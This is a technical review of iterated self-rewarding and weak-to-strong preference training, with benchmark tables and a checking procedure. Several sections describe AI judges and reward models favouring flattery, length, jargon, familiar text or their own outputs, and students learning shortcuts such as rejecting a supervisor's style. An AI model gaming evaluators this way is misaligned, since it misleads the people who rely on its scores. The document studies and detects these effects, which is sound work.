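With DPO, Ye and colleagues' Mistral student did best after one round and got slightly worse with each later one. In a second round, the student writes new answers, ranks them with the weights updated in the first round, and usually trains against a new reference model. This can help, because a better student may write and rank better answers. But once the reference model changes, nothing keeps later models close to the student produced by the first stage.

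### The first self-rewarding loop

Much of the interest in repeated rounds comes from *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, which started from human labels instead of weak ones. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 highly rated human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. A fine-tuned model had produced the judgements, and the researchers kept only those that ranked the answers in the same order as human raters.

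For each new prompt, the model wrote four answers and scored each one out of five, three times. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores formed the preference pair. The first of the paper's three iterations was fine-tuning on human data, so there were only two rounds of DPO.

| Measure | After SFT | After one round of DPO | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, not corrected for length (%) | 9.94 | 15.38 | 20.44 |
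| MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions (out of 10) | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| Agreement with human rankings of answer pairs (%) | 78.7 | 80.4 | 81.7 |
| Average answer length on AlpacaEval | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| GSM8K (%) | 60.27 | 59.29 | 57.70 |
| Natural Questions (%) | 35.48 | 33.07 | 31.86 |

The win rate doubled, but the answers also became 2.3 times as long, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain part of the gain. The model got slightly worse at school maths and factual questions in each round. The researchers suggest this happened because the training prompts had little to do with these tasks, which is plausible. Still, the results give no sign that the loop corrected wrong answers, and the paper concludes that the training mainly helped the model make better use of what it already knew.

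The model's judging also improved, which is the loop's main appeal because a better judge can produce better pairs for the next round. But two rounds of DPO raised its agreement with human rankings by only 3 points, whereas training on human-checked judging examples had raised it by 13.6. A student that learned to judge from a weak supervisor would not have the benefit of those human-checked examples.

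Yuan and colleagues also used an outside model to help decide when to stop training in each round. They saved the model every 200 steps, and Claude 2, which was fairly capable at the time, compared each saved version's answers to 253 validation prompts with those of the previous one. The experiment therefore shows that two rounds can work with a large model, human starting data and an outside judge to choose the checkpoint. Yuan and colleagues expected the gains to level off eventually, but they stopped before that happened.

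### MACPO: several teachers and a deliberately bad twin

Lyu and colleagues tested repeated rounds under weak supervision using MACPO (multi-agent contrastive preference optimization). The method is based on the idea that a model should learn good behaviour from text another model wrote, because it gains little from repeating itself, and learn what to avoid from its own bad text, because that shows the mistakes it is most likely to make.

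The student was Llama 2 70B, and the three weak teachers were Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. For each dataset, Lyu and colleagues split 10,000 training examples into two halves and proceeded as follows:

1. Fine-tune the teachers on good answers from the first half. One teacher then answers the questions in the second half, and the student learns from its answers through SFT.
2. Fine-tune a second copy of each teacher on labelled examples of bad behaviour from the first half. Make a bad twin of the student by training another copy of it on answers from a bad teacher.
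3. Have all three good teachers answer the questions in the second half. For each question, the chosen answer is the one to which the student gives the highest average probability per token, and the rejected answer comes from the student's bad twin.
4. Train the student on these pairs with DPO and an added SFT term.
5. Have the updated student answer the same questions. Each teacher then trains on pairs in which the student's answer is the chosen one and the teacher's own bad twin wrote the rejected one.
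6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with the updated models. The bad twins stay as they are.

Step 3 uses plain log-probability, corrected for length, but only to select among the teachers' answers. This selection partly works against the first idea, because it picks the least surprising of the unfamiliar answers. It also offers little protection against errors the student has already learned from its first teacher.

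The table gives the average score from a separate reward model on a scale of 0 to 100, so the results are only as reliable as that model. The first two columns come from the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of HH-RLHF. PKU-SafeRLHF is another set of conversations with safety labels.

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | PKU-SafeRLHF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on weak labels | 38.30 | 58.49 | 51.44 | 49.41 |
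| SPIN, round 1 | 40.71 | 58.63 | 55.52 | 51.62 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 38.81 | 58.28 | 40.97 | 46.02 |
| Self-rewarding, round 1 | 48.32 | 57.27 | 59.29 | 54.96 |
| Self-rewarding, round 2 | 51.79 | 57.77 | 60.14 | 56.57 |
| Self-rewarding, round 3 | 49.27 | 57.22 | 60.38 | 55.62 |
| MACPO, round 1 | 58.06 | 59.20 | 61.16 | 59.47 |
| MACPO, round 2 | 69.08 | 69.55 | 63.43 | 67.35 |
| MACPO, round 3 | 69.81 | 70.25 | 63.49 | 67.85 |

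MACPO clearly did best. People also preferred its answers when they compared its best student with the best self-rewarding student on 100 prompts from each dataset. Depending on the dataset, they chose MACPO's answer on 56 to 80 prompts and the self-rewarding answer on 11 to 19.

Lyu and colleagues say the self-rewarding student collapses, which is too strong for these numbers. Its average fell by less than a point in the third round and remained 6 points above SFT on weak labels. The score dropped by 2.5 points on helpfulness and about half a point on harmlessness, but rose slightly on PKU-SafeRLHF. Without repeated runs, a change this small could be noise. A more important weakness is that self-rewarding never beat SFT on weak labels on harmlessness in any round, so a student can improve usefully on one goal without improving on another.

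SPIN (self-play fine-tuning) did decline sharply. The original method trains a model to prefer human-written answers to its own. Here, a weak teacher's answers replaced the human ones, so every pair trained the student to prefer the teacher's answer to its own, which is a mistake once the student writes better answers than the teacher. Lyu and colleagues attribute the decline of both methods to training on self-generated text, but this explanation fits SPIN poorly because its chosen answers came from the teacher.

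### What kept MACPO improving

Lyu and colleagues ran three ablations, removing one part of the method at a time, and the outcomes help explain the results. When the student's own good answers replaced the teachers' as the chosen ones, the student's scores fell from the second round on. When the rejected answers came from the weak teachers instead of the student's bad twin, the student did much worse. This agrees with Geng and colleagues' linear analysis, in which using a writer's answers as the rejected ones helps more if the student shares that writer's errors. Freezing the teachers after the first stage also lowered the scores.

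The number of teachers also mattered. With only one, the student got worse after the second round on all three datasets, which is about where the self-rewarding student's average peaked. This is probably because a single teacher's answers soon stop adding anything new. The teacher trains on the student's answers and the student then trains on the teacher's, so after a few rounds the student is indirectly learning from its own text. Three different teachers would probably take longer to converge, but even with three, the third round added only half a point on average, and nobody ran a fourth.

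The comparison with self-rewarding is less conclusive because MACPO appears to have used human-labelled data that the baselines lacked. Its bad teachers learned from labelled examples of bad behaviour, and the student's bad twin learned from one of those teachers, so every MACPO pair carries information from human labels about what to avoid. The appendix describes what the baselines received and mentions no such data. The self-rewarding student sampled two answers per question and graded them itself. This was also a weaker version of the method than Yuan and colleagues' original loop, which used four answers and human-checked judging examples.

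In the first ablation, the student kept its bad twin, and so still benefited from the negative labels, but it used its own answers as the chosen ones and declined from the second round onward. Negative labels alone therefore can't explain why the full method kept improving, though they could explain much of MACPO's 4.5-point lead in the first round. A fairer test would use the same labelled examples to train the self-rewarding student as a judge, or would create the bad twins without human labels.

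### Comparing one round's ranking with the last

CREAM (consistency regularized self-rewarding) needs only the student and its previous version, whereas MACPO needs eight models. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if two successive versions of a student rank the same answers differently, neither ranking should be trusted much. They measure agreement with Kendall's τ. To calculate it, they take the number of answer pairs that both versions order the same way, subtract the number they order differently, and divide the result by the total number of pairs. Five answers make ten pairs, so if the two versions order eight the same way and two differently, τ is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6.

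CREAM converts τ into a consistency rate $C = (\tau+1)/2$, the share of pairs that both versions order the same way (0.8 in this example). It averages $C$ over all the training questions and softens every label in that round by using the conservative DPO loss with $1-C$ as the assumed error rate. CREAM recalculates this rate each round, giving the reversed pairs more weight when the rankings agree less.

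The longest test used the roughly 7-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on human examples. The table shows its average accuracy on five question-answering benchmarks. The plain loop ranked answers by implicit reward and treated every label as correct.

| Rounds of preference training | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 80.24 | 80.99 | 80.71 | 79.32 | 75.55 | 68.59 |
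| CREAM | 80.24 | 81.72 | 83.37 | 83.65 | 83.08 | 82.73 |

This collapse is much clearer than the one in Lyu and colleagues' experiment. The plain loop lost less than 2 points in its second and third rounds together, then 3.8 in the fourth and 7 in the fifth. Its GSM8K score ended at 59.29 per cent, 19 points below where it started. A small loss in an early round can therefore grow into a much larger one. With Llama 2, the plain loop collapsed sooner, from 49.35 to 40.08 in two rounds, while CREAM reached 50.51.

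Smaller steps alone don't explain CREAM's advantage. When Wang and colleagues multiplied the DPO loss by 0.25, Llama 3 scored 81.32 after two rounds, compared with 83.37 with CREAM. A fixed value of $C$, chosen by search, gave 81.29.

Unreliable self-ranking isn't the only cause of decline. When an external reward model ranked Llama 3's answers with help from the benchmarks' own labels, the average score still fell from 83.09 after one round to 82.12 after two, mostly because GSM8K dropped by almost 5 points. Better rankings delay the decline and make it smaller, but repeated DPO can evidently do some damage even with good rankings.

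CREAM reports an average consistency of 0.39 for its first round, which means that the two rankings disagreed on most pairs. If this value entered the loss, the reversed pairs had a weight of 0.61 and the student learned, on balance, to prefer the answer it had ranked last. Some of the disagreement probably came from the method itself, because this round compares the implicit reward with the original model's log-probability, and answers with a high log-probability under that model tend to get a low implicit reward. Another table gives 0.73 for what appears to be the same stage, so it is hard to know how much the reversal contributed.

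After the first round, consistency stayed between 0.81 and 0.92, so the labels were softened only slightly. Consistency was 0.89 in the fourth round, when the score began to fall. High agreement between successive versions therefore doesn't show that training is still helping.

With weak supervision, the main worry is that successive versions of a student have learned the same errors from the supervisor. If both versions rank the supervisor's wrong answer first, CREAM treats the label as reliable. When Wang and colleagues used the external reward model as the second ranker instead, Llama 2's average after one round was 50.16 instead of 48.83, but Llama 3's hardly changed (81.58 instead of 81.72).

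### What the theory of repeated self-reward proves

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* sets out to explain why several rounds might succeed where one fails. Its central quantity is the policy condition number, which depends on how much probability the model gives to its own most likely response $y_t^*(x)$ after $t$ rounds:

$$\kappa_t = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

This is the coverage coefficient from the theory of sharpening, measured again after each round. If the top response has probability 0.5 on half the questions and 0.1 on the rest, $\kappa_t$ is the average of 2 and 10, or 6. It can be very large for long responses. Even if the most likely token has probability 0.9 at each of 200 steps, the whole response has probability of about $7 \times 10^{-10}$, so $\kappa_t$ is about 1.4 billion.

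*Why Self-Rewarding Works* first proves a lower bound for a single round. In the hardest cases, whatever the algorithm, the updated model fails on a share of questions that is at least of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0 \log|\Pi|}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and $|\Pi|$ is the number of models the training could produce. "Failure" means that the updated model gives its own most likely response a probability of one half or less, so greedy decoding may miss it.

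For $T$ rounds, the paper then proves an upper bound. The share of questions on which the final model gives its top response a probability of $1-\delta$ or less is, apart from constants and logarithmic factors, at most

$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{cn}} + \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\;\big(1+\sqrt{cn}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}\right)$$

Here $c$ is the lowest probability the model assigns to its top response on any question in any round, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between its first and second choices. The starting model appears only through $\kappa_0$, whose coefficient shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. The paper concludes that repeated rounds let a model overcome a poor start.

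The printed definitions support a weaker conclusion. Because $c$ covers the starting model as well as the later ones, no term in the average that defines $\kappa_0$ can exceed $1/c$, so $\sqrt{\kappa_0}$ can't exceed $1/\sqrt{c}$. The second term in the brackets is therefore never larger than the first, even after one round, and shrinking it to zero can at most halve the bound. A stronger result might follow if $c$ covered only the later models, but the theorem as stated doesn't show that iteration makes up for a poor starting model.

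A more basic limit is that no definition in the theory refers to a correct answer. The table follows the earlier example of an inherited error through three rounds with β = 1. It assumes that each round reaches the exact solution, that each round uses the latest model as its reference, and that training on other questions does not affect this one. The remaining probability goes to a third answer.

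| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's wrong answer | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.993 | 0.99996 |
| Right answer | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.007 | 0.00004 |
| Condition number for this question | 1.43 | 1.10 | 1.007 | 1.00004 |

The right answer almost disappears, yet this is a complete success by the theory's criterion, because the condition number approaches 1, its best possible value.

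The example also shows why repeated rounds are more dangerous than the first one suggests. After $T$ such rounds, the student's probabilities are proportional to its starting ones raised to the power $(1+1/\beta)^T$. With β = 1, that is the eighth power after three rounds. If the starting student supplied both the ranking and the reference in every round, the power would stay at 2. Compounding matters most for errors that the student has only partly learned. If it starts with the wrong answer at 0.5 and the right one at 0.4, the ratio of wrong to right rises from 1.25 to 1.56, 2.4 and then 6 over three rounds. Any correction from similar questions has to come early, while the student only slightly favours the wrong answer.

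In practice, DPO doesn't reach the exact solution, and majority voting or judging follows a different formula. But any loop that rewards the student's current preferences and then updates them tends to compound in this way.

### When the two answers become too similar

Over repeated rounds, the chosen and rejected answers can also become too similar to provide a useful contrast. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B for four rounds with the usual self-rewarding method and used GPT-4o-mini to score the chosen and rejected answers. The gap between the two scores shrank to a ninth of its original size, and the model's internal representations of the answers became more alike.

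They link this to the gradient of the DPO loss, which for one pair is

$$-\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)$$

where $m$ is the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. The last bracket is the difference between two directions of change. If the answers have nearly the same representation, the directions nearly cancel and the student learns very little from the pair.

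This explains why progress stops but not why the student gets worse, since a gradient of zero would leave it unchanged. The more likely cause of the decline is that small differences are hard to rank. Suppose a judge's errors in comparing two answers have a standard deviation of 1 point. If the true gap is 0.9 points, the judge orders the pair correctly 82 per cent of the time. If the gap is 0.1 points, it does so only 54 per cent of the time. The student may then learn from the judge's biases, such as a bias towards longer answers.

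The remedy takes the chosen and rejected answers from different points in training. In each round, the current model and the original fine-tuned model each write seven answers to every prompt, and the current model grades them all. Its own best answer becomes the chosen one, and the worst answer from either model becomes the rejected one. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more answers to each prompt. If the current model grades the best of these above the existing chosen answer, the new answer replaces it. The current model then trains on the improved pairs.

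Each round trains the model twice, so Wang and colleagues compared two rounds of this method with four of ordinary self-rewarding. With Llama 3.1 8B, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 29.44 per cent, compared with 19.69 for self-rewarding. With Qwen2.5 7B, the Arena-Hard score was 34.4, compared with 21.5. They also tested SFT on only the model's highest-graded answers. The length-corrected win rate rose from 8.73 to 9.58 per cent in two rounds and then fell to 6.63 by the fourth, so removing the contrast with rejected answers doesn't prevent decline.

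None of these models learned from a weak supervisor. Under weak supervision, the original model would be the student just after SFT on weak labels. Its worst answers would probably contain many of the supervisor's mistakes, which makes them promising to use as rejected answers. But the current student still grades the answers. If it has inherited an error on a question, it might keep choosing the supervisor's answer and rejecting the correct ones that the early student sometimes wrote. A wide gap in the grades would then give a clearer training signal toward the wrong answer.

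### How many rounds to run

The experiments differ too much to give an exact rule for when to stop, but their best rounds fall in a narrow range. The table counts only the rounds after the initial SFT, and it includes Ye and colleagues' GSM8K test, in which Gemma 2B supervised Mistral 7B.

| Loop | Rounds run | Best round |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, Llama 2 70B on general instructions | 2 | 2, still improving |
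| Self-rewarding in Lyu and colleagues' tests, on average | 3 | 2 |
| MACPO with one teacher | 3 | 2 |
| MACPO with three teachers, on average | 3 | 3, still improving |
| Plain loop in the CREAM experiments, Llama 3 | 5 | 1 |
| CREAM, Llama 3 | 5 | 3 |
| DPO with a weak judge (Ye and colleagues) | 4 | 1 |
| Label refinement (Ye and colleagues) | 4 | 3 |

No ordinary self-rewarding loop covered here kept improving after its second round. Three modified loops improved for longer, and each had an extra source of answers, a check on the rankings, or a fresh start from the pretrained model. A sensible default is therefore to plan one round, run a second only if the first clearly helped, and save the model after each. A successful second round is not enough reason to run a third.

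The most useful guide is a set of held-out questions with correct answers, which can be much smaller than a training set. Suppose a round changes whether the student is right on 40 of 500 questions. If gains and losses were equally likely, chance alone would typically produce a net change of about 6 questions, so a net loss of 13 or more would be strong evidence of decline. But waiting for strong evidence is a mistake when errors compound. In the plain CREAM loop, the average fell by only 0.28 points in the second round, a change that few test sets could detect, and by the fifth round it was 12 points below its peak. It is safer to require evidence of a gain before continuing than evidence of a loss before stopping. Stopping too early does little harm, since training can resume from the saved model.

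A round can improve the overall score while making inherited errors worse, so that score isn't enough on its own. Suppose the supervisor was right on 300 of the 500 questions and wrong on 200. If the student goes from 260 to 275 correct on the first group but from 90 to 80 on the second, its total rises from 350 to 355 even though it has learned more of the supervisor's mistakes. Another warning sign is a fall in the share of questions for which at least one of many sampled answers is right. The next round then has fewer correct answers to choose from, even if the student's single best answer is right more often.

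When correct answers are scarce, the preference data gives some weaker clues about when to stop. With majority voting and only the student's own text, a question on which all the samples agree produces no pair, so the loop gradually runs out of usable questions. In the earlier example of 100 questions, none of the 85 that passed the threshold would produce another pair after an idealised round. Drawing more samples at a higher temperature, as Prasad and colleagues did, can produce a few more pairs from such questions, but the rejected answers are then increasingly likely to be accidents of sampling. A sharp fall in the number of pairs is a good reason to stop or to add new prompts.

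A judge or an implicit reward can rank almost any two answers, so it has no such natural stopping point. A developer should therefore set a minimum gap between the chosen and rejected scores before the first round. Scoring a small sample of pairs from every round with the same outside model also helps, since the scale of the student's own grades may change as it trains. If the gap closes or the answers grow much longer without any gain on held-out questions, another round is unlikely to help.

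An outside model can also choose the checkpoint within a round, as Claude 2 did for Yuan and colleagues. In a strict weak-to-strong setting, the only outside model may be the weak supervisor. It could give the student lower scores for losing the supervisor's own habits, and so stop the training just as the student began to correct them. Limited human effort is better spent on a few hundred reliable answers to questions that are hard for the supervisor. The developer should keep some of these answers out of every stopping decision, because when one test set is used to pick the best of several checkpoints, the winning score usually overstates that checkpoint's quality a little.

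## Detecting self-preference and checking that the model has improved

A better score on held-out questions shows that a round of training helped, but not why. The student may have dropped some of the supervisor's mistakes, or it may just give its preferred answers more consistently. If another model did the scoring, the answers may only have moved closer to that model's preferences. Part of this problem is self-preference, which can mean that a judge favours an answer because the judge wrote it, because the text looks familiar, or because the answer really is better.

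### Authorship and familiarity

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) showed Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 pairs of news article summaries, one by the model itself and one by another model or a person. They asked each model which summary was better and, separately, which one it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5 per cent accuracy. Fine-tuning on 500 examples raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to above 90 per cent. The better a model recognised its own text, the more strongly it preferred it.

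They then told the models who had written each summary, sometimes with the names swapped. On one of the two datasets, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 preferred whichever summary was labeled with their own name. On the other dataset, and with Llama 2, swapping the names made no clear difference. Telling a model who wrote a summary can therefore affect its judgment, but this doesn't show that models prefer their own summaries because they recognize them when no names appear.

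Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) proposed familiarity as the explanation instead in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They measured it by perplexity, which is low when a model finds each token of a text probable. Their data came from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed 94.5 per cent of the time. When people preferred the other answer, it agreed only 42.5 per cent of the time. The bias is the difference between these rates, 0.520.

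To look for the cause of self-preference, Wataoka and colleagues compared pairs of answers with similar differences in perplexity. Four of six open models favoured the more familiar (lower-perplexity) answer about equally often whether or not they had written it. The researchers couldn't obtain perplexities from GPT-4, the model with the largest bias, so they didn't test whether familiarity explains its bias.

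Later results suggest that familiarity only partly explains self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) examined only the quarter of texts most familiar to each judge. On a ratio where 1 means no self-preference, the judges still averaged 1.48 on coding problems, but only 1.03 on health questions. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), which compared answers in different languages, found correlations of about −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference and the difference in perplexity. In a linear model, the difference in perplexity would explain only 9 to 16 per cent of the variation in preference.

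*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) replaced words in a judge's answers with synonyms, which lowered self-preference. The change affected judges more when they assessed their own text than other models' text, and the paper attributes this to weaker self-recognition. But an unexpected synonym also makes the text less familiar to the model that wrote it, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of weaker self-recognition from that of lower familiarity.

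### When a model is right to prefer its own answer

A strong model often prefers its own answer because that answer is correct. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguished this from bias by using maths, multiple-choice and coding questions with known answers. Eleven judge models compared their own answers with those of seven other models, and the analysis focused on pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

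On maths problems, when Qwen2.5 72B preferred its own answer in such a pair, that answer was correct 96.57 per cent of the time. But when its own answer was the wrong one, the model still preferred it 86 per cent of the time. Both figures can be true because the model is seldom wrong. Suppose its answer is right in 95 of 100 pairs and wrong in five, and it prefers its own answer in 94 of the 95 and four of the five. Its answer is then right in 94 of the 98 pairs where it prefers that answer, but it misses four of its five mistakes. A second stage needs the judge to be reliable on those five pairs.

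Even a judge that defends its own mistakes may not care who made them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, took questions that a judge had answered wrongly and replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer. They then measured how much more the judge favoured its own wrong answer than the replacement:

$$\Delta = s(\text{own wrong answer}) - s(\text{another model's wrong answer})$$

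Here $s$ is the probability that the judge prefers the answer over the same reference answer from a third model. On maths problems, Qwen2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 54.1 per cent, but $\Delta$ was only 20.0 points. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 32.9 per cent and −4.7 points, so it was slightly biased against its own answers. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4 per cent of the measured self-preference remained after this correction. Some models still clearly favoured their own answers, including Llama 3.3 70B on multiple-choice questions, where $\Delta$ was 23.3 points.

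Roytburg and colleagues got similar results when they used only replacements with the same wrong answer. This matters for weak supervision because a student that has learned its supervisor's mistake may accept it from any author. Hiding the author's name wouldn't help with this, but using a judge that has the right answer might.

It is less clear whether the same judge improves by reasoning before it decides. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning first reduced the preference for wrong answers, especially in models trained to reason at length. After applying their correction, Roytburg and colleagues found inconsistent effects, and Qwen models sometimes became more biased. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) concludes from this literature that measurement problems may explain most reported self-preference, while the cause of the rest remains disputed.

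### How the shortcuts enter the loop

Even when the student writes both answers, its judgments can still favour the more familiar one. Ranking by log-probability does this directly, and a prompted judge may do it indirectly. SFT on weak labels has also made the supervisor's phrasing more familiar to the student, so a judge with this bias could favour solutions that sound like the supervisor. A majority vote avoids this bias because it ignores wording.

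Mixed pairs create a different shortcut, which is to always reject the supervisor's text. Suppose 100 questions pass the vote and the supervisor disagrees with the student's majority on 70. Its solution is then the rejected answer in 70 pairs. On the other 30 questions, its solution can be the chosen one only if at least one student sample reached a different final answer. If that happens on 20 of them, there are 90 pairs, and the shortcut gives the correct label for 70 of them, or 78 per cent, without any understanding of the maths.

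A better supervisor can remove the shortcut. If the supervisor disagrees on 40 questions and supplies the chosen answer on another 40, authorship does not predict the label. In MACPO, by contrast, authorship always predicts the label. When Lyu and colleagues use several teachers, familiarity also influences which text the student learns to prefer.

The earlier suggestion that DPO teaches the student to avoid the supervisor's style more than its errors is still a hypothesis, and one can test it in three steps:

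1. Predict the chosen answer in held-out pairs from authorship alone, then from length alone. Accuracy near 50 per cent means that the shortcut isn't available, at least by itself.
2. If authorship predicts the label well, have a separate model rewrite correct solutions in the supervisor's style and wrong ones in the student's style, without changing the reasoning. After DPO, check which solution in each pair has the higher implicit reward. If the wrong one usually does, the student has learned style at the expense of correctness.
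3. Train another copy on the same pairs, but always mark the supervisor's text as rejected. If this copy improves as much as the one trained on the vote, the vote added little.

The first step takes almost no work, but it only shows that a shortcut exists. A student could learn the correct reasoning even if authorship predicts most labels, so the other two steps are necessary.

The link between length and preference varies by dataset. In the datasets that Le and colleagues used, the preferred answer was longer in 59 per cent of pairs in Anthropic's helpfulness data, but in only 34 per cent in RAIL, a harmlessness dataset. A rule that favours longer answers would do better than chance on the helpfulness data and worse than chance on RAIL.

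### Small biases in the data can grow

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured how preference models respond to five features of style: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite an answer to strengthen one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Since rewriting can itself change a text, they then rewrote the result to remove the added feature, and compared the two rewrites. Three people judged each pair.

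The tests covered four reward models trained on the same public data and three commercial models used as judges. Across the five features, the models disagreed with the majority of people in 39.4 per cent of comparisons. The reward models disagreed in more than 50 per cent of comparisons on jargon and vagueness. The commercial judges preferred the flattering version about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, while people preferred it about half the time.

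The training data had only mild versions of some of these biases. When just one of two answers contained jargon, annotators chose it 54.4 per cent of the time. In the rewritten pairs, the features had an average correlation of −0.12 with human preferences, but +0.36 with a reward model's. The reward models had apparently turned weak patterns into strong preferences. The same could happen when DPO trains on pairs in which one author or style is slightly more likely to win.

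Adding pairs in which the rejected answer showed one of these features lowered average disagreement from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent. Disagreement over vagueness fell by 22.8 points, but disagreement over flattery rose from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent because the correction went too far. A developer who penalises a shortcut should therefore compare the result with human judgements again.

These biases can also distort how researchers measure success, for instance through the 6.9-billion-parameter reward model behind MACPO's scores.

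### A ranker that works on one dataset may fail on another

Le and colleagues studied this with separate reward models trained on a weaker model's preferences. They trained the reward models on one dataset and tested them on others in the same broad category, such as helpfulness. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B and its 1-billion-parameter supervisor after training on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences between answers to varied requests. Random guessing would be 50 per cent accurate.

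| Reward model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic's helpfulness data |
|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 74.03 | 52.96 |
| Student trained on weak labels | 75.74 | 54.42 |
| Same model trained on correct HelpSteer3 labels | 79.34 | 60.98 |
| Same model trained on correct labels from Anthropic's data | – | 72.64 |

On the new data, the student was barely better than chance and 18.2 points below a model trained on that data directly. Weak labels account for 6.6 of those points and the change of dataset for the other 11.7. The average gap over all the transfers was 6.37 points, and 5.22 of those remained even with correct labels from the first dataset, so better supervision would close only a small part of the gap.

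Le and colleagues' remedy is ANCHOR, which penalises the student for moving its internal representations far from those of the pretrained model. It raised accuracy on Anthropic's data from 54.42 to 61.15 per cent. When reward models picked the best of four answers from another dataset, UltraFeedback, those trained with ANCHOR were right 2.22 points more often on average than those given ordinary weak-to-strong training. But it didn't always help. Qwen3 8B, trained with ANCHOR on HelpSteer3, scored 56.82 per cent on Anthropic's data, below its supervisor's 59.43.

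Before trusting a ranker's labels in a new round, a developer should therefore test the ranker on the student's latest answers, and preferably on another dataset.

### A checking procedure

The checks below distinguish correction, reinforcement and sharpening. Correction changes the student's usual answer from the supervisor's mistake to the right one, while sharpening only makes the student's usual answers more consistent. More than one of these can happen in the same round.

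| Check | Correction | Reinforcement | Mere sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair labels where the supervisor was wrong | Chosen answers are right more often than rejected ones | Rejected answers are right more often | Correct labels come mostly from questions the student already got right |
| Supervisor's mistakes among the student's usual answers | Fewer, with right answers in their place | More | About the same number |
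| Single-answer accuracy and pass@k | Accuracy passes the old majority-vote score, and pass@k holds or rises | Both fall where the supervisor was wrong | Accuracy approaches the old majority-vote score, and pass@k stays flat or falls |
| Length and variety | Variety falls mainly where answers are now right | Samples increasingly agree on mistakes | Samples agree more on right and wrong answers alike |
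| Judge from another model family | Finds better answers where the supervisor was wrong | Finds worse answers there, even if the student rates them higher | Rates a typical answer higher, but the best of several no higher |
| Control rankings | The student's ranking comes close to the oracle's where the supervisor was wrong | It does worse than shuffled labels there | It beats shuffled labels overall, but not there |

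The developer keeps a few hundred correct answers out of training, some for questions used to make preference pairs and others for new questions, and divides them all by whether the supervisor was right.

#### Auditing the pairs

Suppose the audit covers 200 pairs, each from a different question, and the supervisor was right on half of the questions. The results might look like this:

| Pairs | Supervisor right | Supervisor wrong | Total |
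|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer right, rejected answer wrong | 85 | 25 | 110 |
| Chosen answer wrong, rejected answer right | 5 | 50 | 55 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 25 | 35 |

Overall, the chosen answer is right in 55 per cent of pairs and the rejected one in 27.5 per cent. But where the supervisor was wrong, 75 pairs have exactly one right answer, and in 50 of them the right answer was rejected. A random ranking would be very unlikely to produce at least that many reversals. Training on these pairs would probably reinforce the errors it was meant to remove, and an audit can reveal this before any DPO.

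#### Counting copied errors

The next check counts how many of the supervisor's wrong answers the student repeats as its most common answer. Suppose the supervisor is wrong on 150 questions. At first, the student repeats 60 of these mistakes, makes 30 different ones and gets 60 right. If the counts change to 40, 30 and 80, the student has corrected some of the supervisor's mistakes. If they change to 75, 25 and 50, it has reinforced them. If they change to 40, 50 and 60, it has replaced some of the supervisor's mistakes with its own.

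Some of the repeated mistakes may not come from the weak labels, because different models often make the same errors. Running the same count on a copy of the strong model that never saw those labels gives an estimate of how many the student would have made anyway.

#### Accuracy, pass@k and variety

Single-answer accuracy and pass@k should come from samples drawn at the same temperature before and after training. If $n$ samples include $c$ correct ones, the chance that a random selection of $k$ contains at least one correct sample is

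$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

If five of 50 samples are correct, pass@10 is about 69 per cent. Calculating pass@10 this way for each question and averaging the results gives a more stable estimate than drawing ten samples once.

Another useful check is to compare the new accuracy with the old majority-vote score. In the earlier example, the student's majority answers were already right on 60 of the 85 retained questions, and sharpening alone raised the expected number of correct answers from 47 to 60. A result of 68 would show that at least some of the student's preferences had changed. Counting the questions on which the majority answer changes from wrong to right, and from right to wrong, measures these changes directly.

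A fall in pass@k is a warning sign if the developer plans another round. It matters less after the final round, when the fall may only mean that the student makes fewer lucky guesses.

When checking variety, the developer should look at right and wrong answers separately, because greater agreement among the student's answers is welcome only on questions it now gets right. To check the effect of length, the developer can compare answers of similar length from before and after training. If the improvement disappears, extra length may explain it.

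#### An outside judge

When a program can't check the answers, the judge should come from a different model family from the student and the supervisor. *K-Bench* (2026), which tests models on real scientific requests, shows why. One of its three judges, gpt-5.6-sol, ranked a model from its own developer second of nine, while the other two ranked it fourth.

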